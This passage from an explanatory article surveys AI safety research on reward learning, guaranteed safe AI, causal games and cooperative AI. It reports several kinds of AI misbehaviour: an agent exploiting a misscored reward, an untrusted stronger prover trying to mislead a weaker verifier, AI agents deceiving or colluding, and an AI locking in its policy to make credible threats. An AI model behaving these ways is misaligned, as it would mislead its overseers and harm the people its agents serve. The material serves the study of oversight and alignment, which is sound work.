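### People who change their minds

All three standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at time $t$ the weight $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate extended the theory to this kind of discounting in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a paper for AAAI 2025.

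Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ before the purchase, so it looks better than going home. After the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle this reversal. A "resolute" person sticks to the plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys it. An algorithm that assumed exponential discounting would infer the wrong preferences for the naïve person. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and not using it makes sense only if the purchase itself is worth at least 0, so the algorithm would infer that the person doesn't mind paying for a membership they don't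 use.

Skalse and Abate proved that, even with the right model, behaviour under one form of discounting generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to work out the best policy under another. This holds for nearly all environments of bounded length whenever the two forms weight the next step differently. Someone who wanted an AI system to pursue a person's goals more consistently than the person does would therefore need information besides the person's behaviour.

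### Skalse's case for guarantees

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a February 2025 post, Skalse says he wants this work to lead to "explicit, quantitative safety guarantees" that rest on assumptions other people can inspect. He doubts that purely empirical methods can give enough assurance for very powerful AI. He concentrates on IRL partly because people produce far more behaviour than ratings of AI outputs, so it would be very useful if it worked. If small errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward, he writes, "we should probably give up on IRL". His 2024 results point in that direction, but he also values the problem as a "research whetstone", hard enough to force progress on other questions.

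The agenda also covers learning from human ratings, the usual approach for chatbots. It includes *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), whose main result is that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a learned reward function scores 9,999 of 10,000 possible answers correctly but scores the remaining one, which is worthless, 10 points too high. Its average error is 0.001, but if no other answer scores as highly, an agent that maximises the reward will give the worthless answer every time.

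Skalse says people sometimes ask him whether large language models have made reinforcement learning outdated. He replies that the other ways of directing an AI system, such as imitation and prompting, are limited by what people already know how to do. Training on human games can produce a strong chess program, but inventing new strategies and far surpassing human players takes something like reward maximisation. He adds that his theory is about pursuing a goal over many steps, whatever algorithm produces the behaviour. This is a good answer for systems that optimise a learned reward, but it's less clear how far the theorems apply to a model whose goals come mostly from imitation.

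Skalse's agenda addresses outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for a system. He says it doesn't help with inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that goal. He thinks inner alignment, the subject of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, may be the bigger problem.

Skalse thought a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic in perhaps one to three years with somewhat more attention from researchers, even without strong AI proof assistants. Such assistants now exist, which should make the forecast easier to meet. The three years end in February 2028. The agenda has had some notice, including a link from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, but no complete theory seems to have appeared. In a comment under the post, Skalse says the research should either show how reward learning can solve outer alignment or explain precisely why it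 can't. Research on IRL looks closer to explaining why it can't.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper, applies the same standard to whole AI systems. Skalse is a joint first author, and the 17 authors include Abate, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's result can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

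This is essentially formal verification extended to advanced AI, and the reward-learning results show one way it could fail. If IRL infers the specification from human behaviour, a small error in the behavioural model could make the specification badly wrong, and the verifier would still certify a system that satisfies it. Correcting the world model later might not help, because a reward learned under one transition model can be misleading under another. The danger is smaller for specifications that people write themselves, such as a rule that the system may communicate only through certain channels.

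Critics have focused on the world model because, as with any formal verification, the guarantee is only as good as the model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the framework therefore only moves the problem to the world model. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and a proof based on it will still hold. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a safer backup if observations don't match the model.

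That reply is reasonable for physical quantities, which engineers already know how to bound. It is much weaker for effects on people, where nobody knows what the bounds should be, and very loose bounds could leave the verifier unable to approve anything useful. The defence acknowledges that existing verified systems take a lot of labour to build and are simpler than those the approach would have to handle. It relies partly on AI tools to close the gap.

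### After Oxford

Skalse worked on these papers while he was at Oxford. The title page of *STARC* lists his affiliations as the Department of Computer Science and the Future of Humanity Institute, while the papers he wrote with Abate as his only co-author list just the department. After Oxford he went to an organisation called Deducto, and then to King's College London.

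## Lewis Hammond and James Fox on causal games and cooperative AI

Hammond and Fox study several agents at once, each with its own goal, whereas Skalse's work is mostly about one machine and the goal it learns. Even if every agent has the right goal, their combined behavior is hard to predict, because the best action for one depends on what the others do. As doctoral students, Hammond and Fox developed causal games, which use a graph to work out how such agents will act and how they would respond to a change. Hammond then moved further into cooperative AI, which aims to help AI systems and people reach jointly better outcomes when their interests partly differ.

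### Two robots in a warehouse

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) use the example of two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. It gets 5 points for a quick order and 2 for a slow one, but moving quickly has a 1/3 chance of breaking something, which loses it 3 points. Robot two sees how robot one moves, but not whether anything broke, and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs any breakage, but it loses robot two 1 point and has a 1/2 chance of obstructing robot one, which then gets nothing. Robot two gets 6 points if everything ends up in good repair.

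The expected payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

For example, if robot one moves quickly and robot two stays put, robot one's expected payoff is $5 - 3 \times \tfrac13 = 4$ and robot two's is $6 \times \tfrac23 = 4$.

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents a game like this as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced MAIDs in the early 2000s. This one has five nodes: robot one's move, the breakage, robot two's patrol decision and a payoff for each robot. Arrows run from robot one's move to the breakage, the patrol decision and robot one's own payoff. The breakage and the patrol decision each have arrows to both payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.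 Robot two decides without knowing about the breakage, so no arrow runs from the breakage to the patrol decision.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing only its own policy. Leaving aside policies that randomise, the warehouse game has three:

- *Blanket patrol*: robot one moves quickly, and robot two would patrol whatever robot one did.
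- *Quick*: robot one moves quickly, and robot two patrols only in response to a quick move.
- *Slow*: robot one moves slowly, and robot two patrols only in response to a quick move.

Blanket patrol rests on a non-credible threat. If robot one did move slowly, patrolling would earn robot two 5 instead of 6, so a rational robot two wouldn't do it. The policies still form a Nash equilibrium because robot one never moves slowly, so robot two never has to carry out the threat.

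### Solving the game in parts

Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be solved independently of the rest. The standard definition applies to game trees, which branch at each event and decision. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), by Hammond, Fox, Everitt, Abate and Wooldridge, extended it to MAIDs.

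Their method uses the graph to check which policies each agent needs to know before it can choose well. Robot two sees robot one's move, so it doesn't need to know the policy behind it, but robot one needs to predict robot two's policy. Robot two's decision is therefore a subgame, which the method solves first. Robot two does best to patrol after a quick move (getting 5 instead of 4) and not to patrol after a slow one (getting 6 instead of 5). Robot one then gets 2 either way, so the method keeps both *quick* and *slow* and rules out *blanket patrol*.

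Trembling-hand perfection is a stricter test, which requires a policy to still be best when other agents make occasional mistakes. Suppose robot two wrongly stays put after a quick move with small probability $\epsilon$, and wrongly patrols after a slow one with small probability $\epsilon'$. Robot one now gets $2 + 2\epsilon$ from moving quickly and $2 - \epsilon'$ from moving slowly. It should therefore move quickly, so only *quick* passes the test.

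Solving the subgames in order can be much faster than solving a game tree, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. The speedup comes from independence that the tree doesn't show. One test in the 2023 paper used a nine-agent game in which four pairs play matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The ninth agent wins only if everybody chooses heads. The tree has no smaller subgames, so a solver has to consider all nine agents together. The MAID has a separate subgame for each pair, and using these subgames made solving the game about a thousand times faster.

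That game suits the method unusually well. In the warehouse example, the tree has the same subgames as the MAID, so using the MAID gains little. If every decision depends on every other, neither representation has smaller parts to solve, and both take a similar time.

### Predictions, interventions and counterfactuals

In an ordinary MAID, arrows between events can stand for mere correlation. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows are causal, so researchers can also use it to answer questions about interventions. This distinction follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, each of which requires more knowledge than the one before.

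The warehouse shows the difference if robot one, which is indifferent between its two moves, picks each half the time. Robot two still patrols only after a quick move. This is also an equilibrium. Applying the definitions of Hammond and colleagues gives three different chances that something breaks, before any repair:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Prediction: robot two is patrolling. What is the chance that something broke? | 1/3 |
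| Intervention: somebody forces robot two to patrol. What is the chance that something breaks? | 1/6 |
| Counterfactual: robot two didn't patrol. What would the chance have been if it had? | 0 |

Seeing robot two on patrol is evidence that robot one moved quickly, which makes the chance of a breakage 1/3. Forcing robot two to patrol is no evidence about robot one, which still moves quickly only half the time. In the counterfactual case, robot two stayed put, which shows that robot one moved slowly, and a patrol wouldn't have changed robot one's speed.

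Robot one doesn't know about the intervention in the table when it chooses its policy. If it knew in advance that robot two would always patrol, it would move quickly every time, since that earns it 2 instead of 1, and the chance of a breakage would double to 1/3. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of intervention post-policy and the second pre-policy. To represent pre-policy interventions, they add a node for each agent's policy, with arrows from whatever the agent considers when choosing it. This distinction seems the most useful part of the framework for safety, because a designer who tested a new rule on agents that didn't know about it could badly misjudge its effect.

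Their other main example is a job market in which hard-working people find university easier than lazy people do, so a degree can signal hard work. An automated hiring system's only information about each worker is whether they have a degree. If a lottery decides who goes to university and the firm knows this, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work. With equal numbers of hard-working and lazy people, the system's best policy is then to hire everybody.

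A causal question about a game with several equilibria may have no single answer. If it isn't known which equilibrium the robots are in, the answer to the intervention question is a range from 0 to 1/3. The framework also assumes that all agents know the game and that the modeller knows how they choose their policies. It can represent agents that settle for a good enough policy, but somebody has to specify what counts as good enough.

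### Blame, intent and incentives

Fox (2024) brought this work together in a doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*. Its applications range from designing safe AI systems to analysing economic policy. The 2023 paper formalises several ideas that matter for safety.

One is blame. In the *quick* equilibrium, robot one raises the chance of a breakage from 0 to 1/3 by moving quickly. It would also have earned 2 by moving slowly, so its degree of blame is the full 1/3. If moving slowly had earned it less, the formula would reduce the blame.

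Another is intent. An agent intends an effect when it would have no reason to act if the effect were going to happen anyway. Robot two intends the warehouse to be in good repair, because it would have no reason to patrol if that were guaranteed. Its patrol may also obstruct robot one, but it doesn't intend this, because it would still have reason to patrol if the obstruction were guaranteed.

Hammond and colleagues also apply causal games to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot acts alongside the person whose reward function it is inferring. The graph has a path from the person's preferences, through the person's actions, to the robot's decision, so the robot can have an incentive to respond to those preferences, as the designer wants. But the graph can't show that the robot will infer them correctly, and Skalse's results on misspecification suggest that correct inference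 is the harder part.

### Agents that forget

Each warehouse robot makes one decision. If an agent makes several decisions and forgets what it saw or did earlier, the usual kind of equilibrium may not exist. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a version of matching pennies. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices disagree, he loses.

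Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If Bob flips a coin each time, he contradicts himself half the time and averages −1/2. If he always chooses heads, he never contradicts himself, but Alice can choose her coin to beat him every time. No policy that randomises separately at each decision gives an equilibrium. Bob can solve this by flipping one coin at the start and following it both times, which raises his average to 0. Fox and colleagues call this a mixed policy and draw the coin as an extra node with arrows to both decisions. The arrows show that Bob needs access to the coin's result both times, even though he can't remember his choice.

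Absent-mindedness is worse than forgetfulness, because the agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. In a well-known example, a driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both, but can't tell the exits apart. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1. If the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

$$4c(1-c) + c^2,$$

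which is highest at $c = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. So this driver does best by randomising separately at each exit, whereas Bob does best by randomising once.

These cases can arise in practice. In reinforcement learning, a policy often depends only on the current state, so the agent has no memory of how it got there. A team whose members can't communicate fully is also like a single agent that forgets, because one member may not know what another has seen.

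### Where the ideas came from

This work combines Abate's methods, which compute the chance that a system meets a specification, with rational verification, which Wooldridge and Gutierrez developed to check whether a specification holds in some or all of a game's equilibria. In the warehouse, "nothing breaks" is certain in the *slow* equilibrium but not in the others. The combined approach gives the more informative result that the chance that nothing breaks is at least 2/3 in every equilibrium.

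Hammond worked on this combination with Abate, Gutierrez, Wooldridge and others in a 2021 survey, *Rational verification*. In the same year, *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* extended the method to systems involving chance. Hammond wrote that paper with Gutierrez, Wooldridge and others, but not Abate.

The causal side draws more on the work of Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who had used causal influence diagrams to study the incentives of a single AI system. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2021 that part of their aim was to extend that research to several agents. Everitt is an author of five of the 29 works they cite, and none is by Abate, Wooldridge or Gutierrez. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists Fox and Hammond as members of the Causal Incentives Working Group. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* gives the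 group's wider aim as "a formal theory of safe A(G)I based on causal foundations".

### From control to cooperation

In the *quick* equilibrium, the robots get 2 and 5. If robot one moved slowly and robot two stayed put, they would get 2 and 6, which is better for robot two and no worse for robot one. Even if the robots belong to different companies and each does exactly what its owner wants, the owners miss the better outcome in this equilibrium.

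*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), by Oliver Sourbut, Hammond and Harriet Wood, makes this distinction precise. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand their decisions to an AI agent, and the agents then interact. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act as its principal would want, and a cooperation problem arises when the agents fail to work well together. The paper divides each problem into alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capabilities (how well the players satisfy them). It shows, in theory and in experiments, how these four measures determine the principals' welfare, so making each agent perfectly obedient isn't enough to ensure it.

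*Neural Interactive Proofs* (ICLR 2025), by Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, addresses the control problem of how a weak but trusted system can use answers from a stronger, untrusted one. The idea comes from complexity theory. Suppose a powerful prover says that two networks have different structures, and a weaker verifier can't check this directly. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its nodes and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of being right ten times in a row is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

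Hammond and Adam-Day replace the prover and verifier with neural networks that learn to question and answer each other. They compare several protocols, including some with more than one prover, on a small version of the network problem and on a task in which language models check whether code is correct. The verifier has to learn to use the prover's help without being talked into a wrong answer. The classical guarantee holds against any possible prover, but a trained verifier has faced only the provers from its training, so it may fail against a cleverer one.

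Hammond also led *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report with several dozen co-authors. It describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that is worse than they could have reached. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high. The report lists seven risk factors:

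- information asymmetries, where agents know different things and may deceive each other
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections has large effects
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours harmful behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops
- commitment and trust, where agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats
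- emergent agency, where a group develops goals or abilities that its members lack
- multi-agent security, where interactions between agents create new openings for attack

The factor of commitment shows a limit of the warehouse analysis. Subgame perfection rules out *blanket patrol* because robot two would change its mind. But an AI system that could lock in its own policy, and prove to others that it had, could make credible threats that a person couldn't. Abate isn't an author of the report or of the papers on delegation games and interactive proofs.

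### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Much of Hammond's influence on the field now comes through the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that launched in 2021 with a $15 million endowment and funds research through grants and doctoral fellowships. Hammond has been its acting executive director and is now its research director. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal at the UK AI Security Institute, would become the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026.

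One of the foundation's doctoral fellows, Emanuel Tewolde of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a test of cooperation between language models in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. In CoopEval, a paper for ICML 2026, six models made more than 50,000 decisions in games where self-interest and the common good tend to conflict. A score of 0 means the outcome when everyone acts selfishly, and 1 means the cooperative outcome. With no help, the models averaged 0.072. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of interaction, leaving the models and the underlying games alone:

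| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contracts: agents agree to payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |
| Mediation: agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.695 |
| Repetition: the same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Reputation: agents see a new partner's recent record | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.227 |

A contract would also help the warehouse robots. If robot two promised to pay robot one 0.5 for moving slowly, the payoffs would be 2.5 and 5.5 instead of 2 and 5.

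Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four types of rule can support cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, if every player strictly prefers the cooperative outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The large differences in scores therefore show that language models can fail to find a good equilibrium even when one exists. This is a problem for any method that predicts the models' behaviour from equilibria alone, including causal games. The ranking of the rules is less certain, since the experiments covered only one or two versions of each. Tewolde warns that rules that help agents cooperate might also help them collude.

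### Later posts

Fox finished his doctorate in 2024. According to his staff page at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, he was then research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre that houses researchers from several organisations. He now leads the AI Safety Science programme at Schmidt Sciences. The page also lists Everitt among his supervisors. It's less clear whether Hammond, who had nearly finished his doctorate in late 2023, has completed it, because the foundation's September 2026 announcement gives only his job title.
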